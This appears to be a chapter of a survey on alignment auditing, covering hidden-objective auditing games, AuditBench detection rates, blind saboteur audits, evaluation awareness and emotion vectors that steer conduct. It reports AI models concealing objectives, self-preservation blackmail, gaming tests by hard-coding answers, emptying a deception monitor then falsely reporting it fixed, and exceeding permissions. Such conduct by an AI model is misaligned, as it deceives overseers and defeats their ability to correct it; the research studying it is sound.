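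An AI agent can play the game repeatedly without remembering the answer, which a human team can't do. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an Anthropic project from 2025, gave an agent tools for chat, data analysis and interpretability. A single agent tended to fixate on early hypotheses and solved the game in only 13% of attempts. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised this to 42%. Both interpretability and semantic search were key to winning. The agents are an imperfect substitute for people, and because the researchers also used this game to develop them, the results may exaggerate how well they would do elsewhere.

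### Other ways to get a lead

After the game, the researchers studied eight auditing techniques without blinding. *AI Safety at the Frontier* reports that analysis of the training data and of SAE features worked best. Keyword search was less helpful because an auditor has to know which words to look for.

Some techniques exploited a gap in the model's secrecy training. The model had learned to hide its objective when writing as the assistant, but a language model can continue any text, including the user's side of a conversation. When the researchers let the model write both sides, the "user" sometimes asked pointed questions about the assistant's motives. They also had the model complete third-person descriptions of the assistant, such as an unfinished sentence about the root cause of its strange behaviour. Writing as the user revealed information about reward model biases in 1.2% of samples,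 and the third-person descriptions did so in 11.4%.

Such rates would be too low for a detector that has to work every time, but an auditor needs only one good lead. At 1.2%, the chance of at least one revealing sample in 100 is 1 − 0.988¹⁰⁰, or about 70%. At 11.4%, 20 samples give a chance of about 91%. The auditor still has to recognize the revealing sample among the rest.

The researchers also looked at the features active on the token that marks the start of the assistant's turn. The model hasn't written any of its answer at that point, so these features may represent the assistant's character rather than the topic of the conversation. If so, an auditor could look for suspicious traits without first provoking suspicious behaviour.

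### What the grading required

The teams did not have to describe a circuit, and the winning team did not have to measure its feature's faithfulness, ablate the feature or explain how it affected the model's answers. A feature that was merely correlated with the biases would have worked just as well, because it only had to lead to the documents, which anyone could then read. In the game, a lead succeeds if it ends in a correct report that others can check, even if the auditor knows little about the underlying mechanism.

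A team's report had to identify the root cause and list the biases, so noticing the chocolate and a few other quirks was not enough. This standard requires a kind of completeness, but for behaviours rather than parts of the network. The list can also be checked without an answer key, because each item predicts what the model will do when someone asks for, say, a recipe or a poem.

This standard works partly because the training data stated the objective. Anthropic says auditors can't expect a small set of documents to explain everything that is wrong with a real model. If an objective developed by accident over millions of training examples, an auditor who traced a suspicious feature back to the training data might find only scattered, ordinary text. The auditor would then need to support the suspicion in another way, such as by showing that the feature causes the behaviour or by using it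 to predict new misbehaviour.

The game also did not test for false alarms, because its only model did have a hidden objective. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave an auditor three models trained to sabotage Anthropic's work and two benign ones. With the help of an automated agent, the auditor classified all five correctly within two hours. But the saboteurs had not been trained in concealment, and the agent's reports and scores exposed only one of them. The auditor caught the other two by reading individual transcripts. The study does not establish how often audits fail across larger collections of models.

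### The mechanism behind the biases

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), published on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, other researchers studied how the planted objective works inside the network. They used a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that replaces part of the network's computation with features, to draw attribution graphs. These graphs map how features affect one another and the output on a particular prompt.

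They found a feature that represents the biases from the invented study. In ordinary text, it is active almost only where the study or its biases come up. But when they formatted 100 short questions and statements as conversations between a human and an assistant, it was active in all 100. Without that format, only one activated it, a request to write a poem, which relates to one of the biases. The researchers had not trained the transcoder on any conversations, so it had not simply learned to associate this feature with the format. They conclude that the model's training had tied the biases to the assistant's character.

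They then suppressed this feature and several related ones to see whether the biased behaviour depended on them. After a one-line poem, the model's probability of beginning a rhyme about the poem fell from about 48% to about 12%. After a list of law schools, the model had told the user to call 911 in 42% of 50 samples and to vote in 56%. Suppressing the features reduced these figures to 6% and 0%. Training directly rewarded the advice to vote but not the rhyme or the call to 911, which are held-out biases, so the same group of features contributes to both kinds of behaviour.

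The chocolate example differs in that the path from the bias features to the answer was weak. When the model was asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, it answered "Chocolate". Stronger paths to this answer came from features for cooking topics such as herbs, which have nothing to do with reward models. Training had apparently both reinforced the general tendency and created a direct habit of mentioning chocolate. Pushing the bias features in the negative direction still changed the answer to "vegetables", so both routes matter.

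The model has a shared mechanism for pleasing reward models, and at least one of the 47 trained behaviours also has a separate mechanism. For someone who wants to understand the model, this answers a question that the behavioural definition leaves open. An engineer would also need to know this, because an edit that removes the shared mechanism could leave that behaviour in place.

The auditing teams won without this knowledge. The Transformer Circuits Thread study warns that the method that produced it is still quite likely to miss computations that matter for safety, so finding nothing would be only weak evidence that a model is safe. The researchers also knew the objective before they began. They suggest that auditors inspect the features active in every conversation with the assistant, which wouldn't require knowing the objective in advance.

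### The open replication

Outsiders cannot examine the activations of Claude 3.5 Haiku. In December 2025, Sheshadri and colleagues released a replication based on Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights anyone can download. They trained the model on the same invented documents, then trained it to act on 46 biases and held out 5. The second stage used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour one response in a pair over the other. Finally, they trained it to resist attempts to reveal its secret.

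The model acts on the held-out biases, but this was not inevitable. A version trained simply to imitate high-scoring responses acted on the trained biases more often, but on the held-out ones less often than it had after reading the documents alone. By the behavioural standard, that version had learned habits without the objective. The researchers suspect that their filter missed some examples where a held-out bias could have applied but did not, and that these examples taught the model to ignore the bias. DPO would have avoided the problem because it learns only from the differences between paired responses.

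In the test with news articles, the replication catered to preferences attributed to reward models only slightly more than to those attributed to people, and the confidence intervals largely overlapped. The evidence that it is pursuing high scores in general, rather than acting out the biases in the documents, is therefore weaker than for the Haiku model.

This model hides its objective better than the Haiku model, though. In automated interrogations, it almost never mentioned reward model biases, even when the interrogator knew the objective or could write the beginning of its answers. Having the model write as the user or describe the assistant in the third person also revealed almost nothing. An auditor who relied on the rates from the Haiku model would have greatly overestimated how often this model reveals its objective.

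Sheshadri and colleagues also tried an existing SAE that had not been trained on the invented documents. They examined the 20 features most active at the start of the assistant's turn. One of these was active both on the documents about the biases and on the words where the model acted on a bias, such as a needless decimal place or a film recommendation. In the original Llama model, however, the same feature responds mainly to technical text, including chemistry and machine learning, so an auditor who looked up its usual meaning could easily have passed over it. The researchers did not run an auditing game and say they don't know whether the feature would have helped a team find the objective.

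Later work has tried to make this model describe itself. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used hundreds of other models with known behaviours to train an add-on that makes a model report what it has learned. Over 100 general questions, the replication reported 16 of the 52 behaviours with the add-on, compared with 2 without it. But it never reported trying to get high scores from reward models, so an auditor would have had a partial list of behaviours without their root cause. *Split Personality Training* (2026) instead trains a second, "honest" persona to review the model's answers. This persona identified the specific bias behind an answer, whereas the model detected none of its own misbehaviour when asked to review itself.

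The model may be unable to report its objective, although such failures to disclose are usually read as concealment. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked the replication and the original Llama model 22 yes-or-no questions about hidden objectives and training, and judged both models' self-reports unreliable. Before its final training, the replication did attribute its quirks to biases in reward models. That shows it knew about the biases, but it could have been repeating what the documents say about AI models in general rather than reporting on itself. The difference matters for lie detectors, which need examples where the model knows the truth and says something else.

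## How often audits miss a hidden behaviour

Unlike the teams in the auditing game, an auditor of an ordinary model doesn't know whether there is anything to find, and may find nothing. Finding nothing is more reassuring the more often the same search succeeds on models that do have a hidden behaviour. The auditing game, with four teams and one model, was too small to estimate that success rate. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) estimated it in *AuditBench* by running an automated investigator thousands of times on 56 models.

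### Fourteen behaviours, 56 models

All 56 models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, the open model also used to replicate the auditing game. The researchers trained each one to play a fictional assistant, PRISM-4, with one of 14 unwanted behaviours. Flattery shows up in almost any conversation, but other behaviours appear only in certain situations, such as a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, or uncritical praise that only Anthropic researchers receive. Many of the 14 are habits rather than objectives, so the success rates may not carry over to an objective that a model pursues across many settings.

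The researchers planted the behaviours in two ways. They trained half of the models on 6,000 conversations, 3,000 that demonstrate the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained the other half on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. At this stage many models still described the behaviour when questioned. In a blog post about the benchmark, Sheshadri and colleagues report that the conversation-trained models did so on about 9% of test prompts and the document-trained ones on 51%.

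They then trained the models not to confess, again in two ways. They trained some to imitate transcripts from which another model had removed the confessions. They trained the rest with Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which also uses the original confessions as examples to avoid. KTO cut the confession rates to about 1% and 2%. Combining the 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two kinds of secrecy training gives 56 models.

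The investigator is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It questions the target model, follows up on what it notices, and then makes up to ten guesses about the planted behaviour. A run succeeds if another model judges that any of the guesses is correct. The agent could always chat with the target and usually had one additional tool. The researchers ran it 16 times on each target model with each of 13 sets of tools.

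| Tool added to chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, in batches | 58.0% |
| Writing as the user, in batches | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, in batches | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three, without batches | 34.5–35.0% |
| Results of Petri, an automated behavioural audit | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

None of the three best tools requires access to activations. One of them, text completion, has the model continue raw text outside any conversation. Auditors also tried the other two on the Haiku model. "In batches" means a second model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts, runs them all and gives the investigator the results.

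Text completion in batches succeeded in 58.0% of runs on average, but it did much better on document-trained models than on conversation-trained ones. On document-trained models, it succeeded in 86.6% of runs after imitation training and 82.6% after KTO. The four groups of models are the same size, so its average on conversation-trained models must have been about 31%. The conversation-trained models with KTO were the hardest group. On these models, nine of the twelve tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

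The effect of internal tools also depended on how the models were trained. The five tools were an SAE, the logit lens, two kinds of steering, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words. On document-trained models with imitation training, they raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. Steering towards honesty lowered it by 11 points on these models, so the other four tools must have averaged about 51%. On conversation-trained models with imitation training, the internal tools made almost no difference (34.4% against 33.5%). On models trained with KTO, they lowered the success rate by 3.5 points for document-trained models and 3.8 points for conversation-trained ones.

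### The value of a clean result

Let p be the probability, before the audit, that a model has a hidden behaviour. Let d be the share of such models that the audit catches, and f the share of harmless models on which it raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, Bayes' rule gives the remaining risk:

remaining risk = p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f))

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 models have a hidden behaviour and that the audit never raises a false alarm. A tool that catches 58% of those 100 misses 42, so 942 models get a clean result and about 4.5% of them have the behaviour. With chat alone, which catches 35.5%, the figure is about 6.7%. A clean result from the first tool therefore roughly halves the original 10% risk, while one from chat alone reduces it by a third. At the 31% implied for text completion on conversation-trained models, the remaining risk is about 7.1%.

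Repeating the search helps less than it would if each run had an independent chance of success, because failures cluster. If runs were independent, two clean results from the 58% tool would leave a risk of about 1.9%. With chat alone, however, the agent found a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, a tendency to defer to mistaken users in 17 of 64, and, on one model, opposition to AI regulation in 1 of 16. An auditor could repeat the chat audit on that last model many times and learn very little.

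Changing the tool can help more. On the same model, the number of successful runs out of 16 rose from 1 to 14 with activation oracles, to 8 with the SAE, and to 15 with text completion or prefilling in batches. With the results from Petri, the agent found deference in 41 of 64 runs but the concern for animal welfare in only 37. So a second clean result is more informative if it comes from a method with different blind spots.

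### Good evidence, wrong guess

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the investigator agent. In one test, a model that knew the planted behaviour judged whether a tool's output would point an auditor towards that behaviour. Tools that did well in such tests often failed to improve the agent's results.

Part of the explanation is that the agent neglected its tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion without batches, the agent never used it. When it could prefill answers, it often supplied words that the model would probably have written anyway. The batch versions do this work for the agent, which may be why they did so much better than the versions without batches.

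A tool can also draw the agent away from a better strategy. After reading Petri's summaries, the agent questioned the target about a third as often as it did with chat alone. In half of these runs, it used its questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, that were unrelated to the planted behaviours. Steering towards honesty was worse because the steered models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent investigated those faults.

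The hardest step was turning a clue into the right hypothesis. One model had learned to hard-code the expected answers to impossible programming tests and present the result as a solution. The SAE revealed a closely related feature, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code. Another model grew peppier as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy.

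As with the chocolate recipe, someone who knows the answer can recognize the relevant feature much more easily. Evaluations that give the judge the answer therefore overstate how much a tool will help. Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as agents improve, and Haiku 4.5 is well behind today's best models. But more capable models may also be better at hiding what an auditor is looking for.

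### False alarms

Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark does not measure how often the investigator agent would report one in a model that has none. The instructions also tell the agent that the model has a planted behaviour, and encourage it to submit close to ten candidates if the evidence supports that many. A successful run can therefore include nine wrong guesses. The success rates measure how often the right answer is on the list, which is useful to an auditor who can check every candidate.

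The illustration above assumed that somebody does this checking and never makes a mistake. If the audit raised a false alarm on half of all harmless models, a clean result from the 58% tool would leave a risk of 8.5% rather than 4.5%. If it flagged harmless models as often as models with the hidden behaviour, a clean result would leave the risk at 10%, the same as before the audit.

A guess can also be true of the model and still count as wrong because it doesn't match the answer key. The researchers did not remove the oddities that Llama already had, and they accidentally added another through an error in the KTO data, which made some models finish an answer and then write the user's reply as well. A scan of 11,060 investigation transcripts found this in 20.3% of them. An agent that reported the fault would have been marked wrong. The researchers later corrected the data, retrained the models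 and repeated the experiments.

### Three saboteurs and two benign models

The blind audit by Treutlein and colleagues did include models with nothing to find. It tested five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with knowledge of Anthropic's internal work, three of which were saboteurs. To make the saboteurs, the researchers instructed a model to sabotage that work, removed the instructions and the secret planning from the transcripts, and trained the saboteurs on the rest. One learned from flagrant sabotage and two from subtler sabotage. One of those two also learned from documents that gave Claude a motive, describing how it turns against Anthropic after seeing the company commit serious safety violations.

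Petri tested each model in about 2,100 conversations based on roughly 700 short instructions. In one conversation, a program that monitors AI outputs for signs of deception kept crashing, and the flagrant saboteur had to repair it. The model emptied the lists of patterns that the program searches for, then reported that it had fixed the problem.

The auditor, who does similar work on Anthropic's new models, put the probability of sabotage above 97% for the saboteurs and below 50% for the benign models. One benign model, acting as a monitor, gave a clearly false report, but the auditor found no further clear examples. A probability below 50% can still be high enough to justify considerable suspicion, and an auditor who acted on less evidence might have held back a benign model too.

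Petri's overall reports exposed only the flagrant saboteur. Its summaries of individual conversations nearly always flagged the sabotage by the other two, but this evidence was lost when the system condensed thousands of conversations into one report and a few average scores. All five models misbehaved erratically more often than the released Sonnet 4.5, which raised the benign models' averages too. If the benign models had behaved as well as the released one, the scores alone would have exposed all three saboteurs.

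Five correct answers are encouraging but too few to estimate either error rate precisely. An auditor who catches only 37% of such saboteurs would still catch three out of three about one time in 20. With only two benign models, the false-alarm rate could be anywhere from zero to well over half.

These saboteurs were also easy to catch in some respects. They had no training in concealment, and they sometimes sabotaged programming work unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the auditor more chances to notice. Treutlein and colleagues expect a model that only ever does slightly poor work to be much harder to catch. Each lapse would look like an honest mistake, so an auditor would have to compare average performance over many tasks, which the researchers have not seen their automated agents do effectively.

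### Planted and natural behaviours

All of these rates come from behaviours that researchers planted through narrow fine-tuning, which is further training on a single subject. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that this leaves marks that a behaviour acquired in broader training might not. They ran 10,000 random web texts through a model before and after its fine-tuning and averaged the difference for each of the first five tokens:

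trace = average of (activations after fine-tuning − activations before)

The trace was related to the subject of the fine-tuning even though the texts were not. The researchers converted the trace into words related to that subject and also used it as a steering vector. One model had learned false facts about baking cakes. When the researchers steered this model with its own trace and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began to write about a method for baking cakes.

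They then gave the traces to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what 33 models had learned. It identified the broad subject for 91% of the models with the traces and five questions to each model, and for 82% with the traces alone. Without the traces, it identified the subject for 39%, even with 50 questions.

Internal evidence therefore helped far more here than in AuditBench. But Minder and colleagues regard the traces as a form of overfitting. If every training text is about cakes, a model can predict them better by representing cakes all the time. Removing the trace made three models worse at predicting their fine-tuning texts, and made two of them better at predicting ordinary text. Adding unrelated text to the training data weakened the traces. When the data contained equal amounts of each kind of text, the agent could no longer reliably identify the subject. In some models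 the extra text also weakened the false beliefs, so the researchers could not always remove the trace without weakening the behaviour. Broad training of the kind that turns a language model into a chatbot left little or no trace.

This may help explain why the document-trained models in AuditBench were easier to audit. All their documents concerned the planted behaviour, while half of the conversations used to train the other models were ordinary. But the documents also describe the behaviour in words, and the benchmark doesn't separate the two effects. Either way, internal tools will probably do worse on a behaviour that emerged gradually from varied training than on one that researchers planted with documents. It is less clear whether audits as a whole would do worse, because a model may not have been trained not to confess a natural behaviour, and some natural behaviours would be obvious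 to anyone who talked to the model.

### Models that suspect a test

An audit can also miss a behaviour because the model acts differently when it appears to be under test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models before their release, warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that allow models to be monitored are weakening. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says that Anthropic's recent model Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of episodes in one of the institute's pre-release tests.

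A model can consider that it might be under test without concluding that it is, or behaving differently because of it. But if a model sabotaged one conversation in 200, and never did so when it had considered that possibility, an audit could easily miss the sabotage. An audit of 2,100 conversations would normally contain about ten examples. If the model considered the possibility in 96% of the conversations, only the other 84 could contain sabotage. There would be about a 66% chance (0.995⁸⁴) that none of them did, in which case even a perfect reading of every transcript would find nothing.

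Anthropic has used interpretability tools in its own audits to check whether the model suspected it was being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that an investigator with access to Mythos 5.2's internal states reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. In 43% of transcripts, the score was 6 or more, meaning that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this affected a substantive choice. For three earlier models, the share was between 32% and 36%. These tools help auditors judge how far to trust a transcript, whatever behaviour they are looking for. However, cheema objects that Anthropic hardly estimates how the suspicion changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. Without that estimate, an auditor cannot tell how much to discount a clean result.

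Bad behaviour is easier to interpret than good behaviour. During a cybersecurity evaluation by AISI in July 2026, another Anthropic model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. They found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning describes the setting as simulated. Good behaviour from a model that suspects a test deserves less weight, because the suspicion may be the reason for it.

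## Emotion representations that change a language model's conduct

An audit usually starts from something a model does, but Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (April 2026) starts from representations inside the model of emotions such as desperation and calm. It reports that these representations affect conduct. When Anthropic's interpretability researchers strengthened the representation of desperation in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model more often resorted to blackmail and cheated on programming tasks.

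Anthropic calls such representations "functional emotions" because they influence the model's behaviour somewhat as emotions influence people's. The term leaves open whether the model feels anything. In the blackmail experiment, the model acts to avoid replacement, and desperation affects how far it will go. The emotion vectors therefore belong to the part of a goal-related circuit that turns a goal into action, rather than the part that represents the goal.

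### Vectors for 171 emotions

The researchers listed 171 words for emotions and had Sonnet 4.5 write short stories in which a character experiences each one. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, describes the procedure in detail. There were 100 topics and 12 stories for each combination of topic and emotion, or 205,200 stories in all. The researchers ran the stories through the model and averaged its activations from the 50th token of each story onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear. Then they calculated:

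emotion vector = average activations on stories about that emotion − average across all 171 emotions

The result can still pick up features of the text unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, the researchers recorded activations on emotionally neutral dialogues, found the main directions in which the activations varied, and removed those directions from every emotion vector.

The researchers then checked the vectors on a large collection of other documents and found that each was most active on passages clearly linked to its emotion. They also tested a message in which a user says they took a dose of the painkiller Tylenol and asks for advice. As the researchers raised the dose to life-threatening levels and changed nothing else, activity along the "afraid" vector rose and activity along the "calm" vector fell. The vectors must therefore respond to what the number means, not only to emotional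 words.

The vectors mostly track the emotion most relevant to the current text, no matter whose it is. While Claude writes a story, they track the character's emotions, and afterwards they may return to representing Claude's own, so a high reading for "desperate" may not reflect Claude's emotion.

The researchers also compared the vectors with the model's stated preferences. They asked the model to choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities, which ranged from being trusted with something important to helping defraud elderly people. It usually chose the activity that more strongly activated vectors for pleasant emotions. Steering the model with such a vector while it read an option made it more likely to choose that option.

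Later findings complicate this. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) cites Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Across several models, emotion readings on preferred tasks correlated with arousal, or emotional intensity, at 0.35 to 0.43, but with pleasantness only at −0.14 to 0.22. The system card also includes an outside assessment by Eleos AI Research, which found that Mythos Preview's stated preferences about harmless tasks only weakly predicted which ones it would choose to do.

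### Blackmail and cheating

In the blackmail test, the model plays Alex, an AI assistant that handles email at a fictional company. It learns from the emails that the company is about to replace it with another AI system, and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. The researchers used an early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5. The released version rarely resorts to blackmail.

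The "desperate" vector first became active as the model read the executive's pleas to a colleague to keep quiet, so at that point it represented someone else's desperation. It became active again as the model wrote its own response, and spiked when the model reasoned that it had only seven minutes left and decided on blackmail. The activity returned to normal when the model went back to ordinary emails.

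Without steering, the model chose blackmail 22% of the time across a set of similar scenarios. Steering towards "desperate" raised this rate and steering towards "calm" lowered it. The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, give the steered rates as 72% and 0%. They attribute the 72% to strengthening desperation and suppressing calm together, whereas Anthropic describes steering with each vector separately. The figures are therefore better evidence of how far steering can move the rate than of the effect of either vector alone.

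Other emotions had less predictable effects. A moderate push towards "anger" increased blackmail, but after a strong push the model told the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage. Someone who looked only at the blackmail rate could mistake this for an improvement. Weakening "nervous" also increased blackmail, perhaps because it made the model less hesitant.

The second experiment used programming tasks that the model could not complete honestly. In one, it had to write a function that sums a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. Its first solution was correct but too slow. It then noticed that all the test lists shared a mathematical property and wrote a shortcut that passed the tests but would fail on lists without it. This is reward hacking, which means satisfying the measure of success without doing the task. Activity along the "desperate" vector rose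 after each failure, spiked when the model considered cheating, and subsided once the tests passed.

As expected, steering toward "desperate" again increased cheating, and steering toward "calm" reduced it. But the written reasoning did not always reveal the cause. When the researchers weakened "calm", the model wrote outbursts in capital letters as it cheated. Strengthening "desperate" increased cheating just as much, but the reasoning sometimes looked composed and methodical. A monitor that reads only the text could miss such cases.

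### Side effects of calm

According to The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, activating representations of "happy", "loving" and "calm" made Claude sycophantic. It agreed with users when it shouldn't have, so the results above may not justify making models calmer in general.

Anthropic found a more serious side effect in an earlier version of Mythos Preview. The researchers collected real programming sessions in which the model had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files or overwriting a colleague's work. They cut each transcript off just before the destructive act and had the model continue. Steering towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made it deliberate less and do more damage, while steering towards frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect. In unsteered sessions, representations of pleasant emotions were also more active before destructive acts than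 before similar moments when the model stopped to think.

Calm therefore reduces blackmail and cheating but increases at least one other kind of misconduct. An engineer who tested only for the first two would have missed the increase.

The effects may also depend on the model. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) describes steering open models along two broad axes, the pleasantness and intensity of an emotion, and reports that lowering the intensity reduced sycophancy. Calm is a low-intensity emotion, but it did not reduce sycophancy in Claude. Its pleasantness may matter more than its low intensity, or the models may differ.

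### Emotion or situation

Peiris proposes another reading of these experiments, in which the model may organize its representations around kinds of situation, with variables such as how many options are left, whether anyone is watching and whether an action can be undone. People describe situations in emotional language, so vectors built from emotional stories would partly align with these variables. On this reading, the "desperate" vector represents something like "an agent that is running out of options", and steering with it would work only where the emotion and the situation coincide.

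Some of the best evidence for this view comes from the destructive acts. Paranoia is an unpleasant emotion and perfectionism is a character trait, yet steering towards either makes the model deliberate more and do less damage. Both may put the model in a situation that calls for care. Peiris also cites the model's cheating while sounding composed, arguing that a truly desperate agent should sound desperate. This is weaker evidence, because people can be desperate without showing it.

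Peiris also cites a session in which Mythos Preview tried to prove an unprovable inequality. Activity along the "desperate" vector rose during the failed attempts and dropped when the model settled for a trivial special case. "Hopeful" and "satisfied" then rose as it presented a final proof that was wrong. Peiris finds this satisfaction hard to explain as an emotion, but a person who believed the proof was right would be satisfied too. The example shows only that the vectors do not track whether the work is correct.

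Peiris objects that the emotional account is hard to falsify, since one can always name another emotion to explain another behaviour. The situational account has the same weakness unless someone specifies the situations in advance. The two accounts may also be compatible. In the psychology that Goldenberg and Gross summarize, an emotion arises from evaluating a situation, so a representation of having no way out could be part of desperation.

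Goldenberg and Gross object instead that the vectors represent *concepts* of emotions. They argue that a real functional emotion would reorganize processing, for example by narrowing attention or speeding up decisions. The experiment on destructive acts comes closer to showing this, because steering changed how much the model deliberated before it acted.

Peiris suggests separating the two interpretations by applying emotion probes to two episodes that Anthropic had analysed with SAE features and a tool that describes activations in words. In one, the model gave itself permissions it was not supposed to have and designed its exploit to delete itself afterwards. In the other, it came across a forbidden answer by accident, submitted it, and widened the stated margin of error to avoid suspicion. Features for concealment and strategic manipulation were active in both episodes. If the emotion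 probes showed no change, the emotion vectors would be failing to detect something important for safety. Anthropic's system card does not report emotion readings for these episodes, and Peiris could not tell whether anyone had taken them.

A flat reading would be a problem for monitoring, but it would not show what causes the cheating. Peiris therefore also suggests checking whether SAE features related to cheating become active before the "desperate" vector rises, though this would show only the order of events. A more direct test would separate the emotional part of a representation from the rest and steer with each part alone.

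### Tests on open models

Several groups have looked for emotion vectors in open models, but most studied how the vectors are arranged rather than how they affect conduct. Hollowell repeated Anthropic's procedure on Gemma 2 27B, a model not trained as an assistant. As in Claude, the vectors differed most along a direction that correlates with human ratings of pleasantness (0.72, compared with 0.81 in Claude). *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) reports correlations of up to 0.76 and 0.83 in two smaller models. The match with intensity was less reliable and depended strongly on which model had written the stories. Neither study used the vectors to steer a model.

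In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Bin Ather and colleagues (2026) removed emotion directions from the activations of two small Qwen models classifying tweets as positive or negative. This reduced accuracy by 2.39 and 1.10 percentage points more than removing random directions when both removals changed the activations by the same amount. On film reviews, the extra loss was smaller and not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Khan and colleagues conclude that their results do not establish a specifically emotional mechanism.

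In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) come closest to the direct test. They had three open models write stories about everyday tasks, such as tuning a piano or recovering lost data, that were going either well or badly. The stories described only what happened to the work, with no emotional language and no cheating. The difference in average activations between the two kinds of story gave a vector for "task badness". When the models read a message that a fix had failed for the Nth time, the vector's activity rose with N until about ten failures. Changing another number in the message, the seconds the test had taken, had no comparable effect.

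The researchers then gave Qwen3.6-27B programming tasks with contradictory tests, which it could pass only by cheating, for instance by editing a test. On one task it cheated in 97% of runs. The researchers subtracted various vectors from the model's activations, scaling each vector to a quarter of the activations' overall size.

| Vector subtracted | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| None | 97% |
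| Nostalgia | 83% |
| Task is impossible | 80% |
| Task is hard but progressing | 77% |
| Desperation | 64% |
| Task badness | 39% |
| Task badness, emotional part only | 33% |
| Task badness, remaining part only | 70% |

A random vector left the rate unchanged. For the last two rows, the researchers split the task badness vector into the part that 53 emotion vectors can reproduce and the part they cannot, and scaled both to the same length. The emotional part made up 34% of the original vector's squared length but had the stronger effect.

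This counts against the simplest situational reading, in which emotion vectors are a poor substitute for the real cause, but it does not refute Peiris. If emotion vectors contain information about situations, then so does the "emotional" part. The remaining part may also contain material unrelated to the task, which would weaken its effect. The results suggest that desperation alone is too narrow a label, because a blend of unpleasant emotions had a larger effect.

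Labels can also wrongly suggest that two directions are opposites. Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, found a direction in the smaller Qwen3-8B that represents whether the model's current approach is likely to succeed. Steering towards low values made the model backtrack more, and steering towards high values made it persist. When Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues rebuilt the axis in their own Qwen model, it was orthogonal to task badness (cosine similarity 0.00), although it sounds like the opposite. The different construction methods may be part of the reason.

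The results for the other two models are more mixed. In Gemma-4-31B, subtracting task badness at a strength of 0.12 reduced cheating on a contradictory programming task from 42% to 20%. On business assignments where the model could copy a competitor's work, steering had no significant effect, possibly because the instructions did not clearly forbid copying. In GPT-OSS-20B, subtracting task badness reduced cheating from 18.7% to 4.0%, but one of two random vectors reduced it further, to 1 run in 146. That vector apparently made the model reason for longer and find more honest solutions. The GPT-OSS result is therefore poor evidence that task badness in particular affects cheating in that model.

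### From a lever to a cause

Steering experiments can show that activity along a vector changes a model's behaviour, but they do not prove that this activity caused the behaviour when it arose without steering. Similarly, pressing a car's accelerator makes it go faster, but this does not prove that a car rolling downhill is moving because somebody pressed the accelerator. To know whether the activity caused a model to cheat in a particular run, we need to know whether the model would still have cheated if the activity had not risen.

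At least in Qwen, activity along the task badness vector rises before the model cheats, as it would if it contributed to the cheating. The projection on the vector, which measures this activity, went from about 3.8% to 6.1% of the activations' overall size in the ten turns before the model cheated. In runs without cheating, it rose by only 0.2 percentage points over the same stretch.

But task badness naturally rises by only 2.3 percentage points, about a tenth of the 25 points that the researchers added or subtracted. On a second task, where Qwen normally cheats in 41% of runs, adding 12.5 points raised the rate to 75%. If the effect were proportional, the natural rise would add only about 6 percentage points to the cheating rate. This crude estimate may be too low, because the researchers steered at a single layer and a natural change may extend over many. Still, Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues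 conclude that task badness probably accounts for only part of natural cheating.

Subtraction has a related problem, because it puts the model in a state that it would probably never reach by itself. Taking 25 points away from a level of 6.1% leaves about −19%, far below both the 3.8% from before the failures and the 0.8% to which the level falls by the end of runs with cheating. A better test of the natural cause would hold the projection at 3.8% while the failures accumulate, change nothing else, and measure how many runs still end in cheating.

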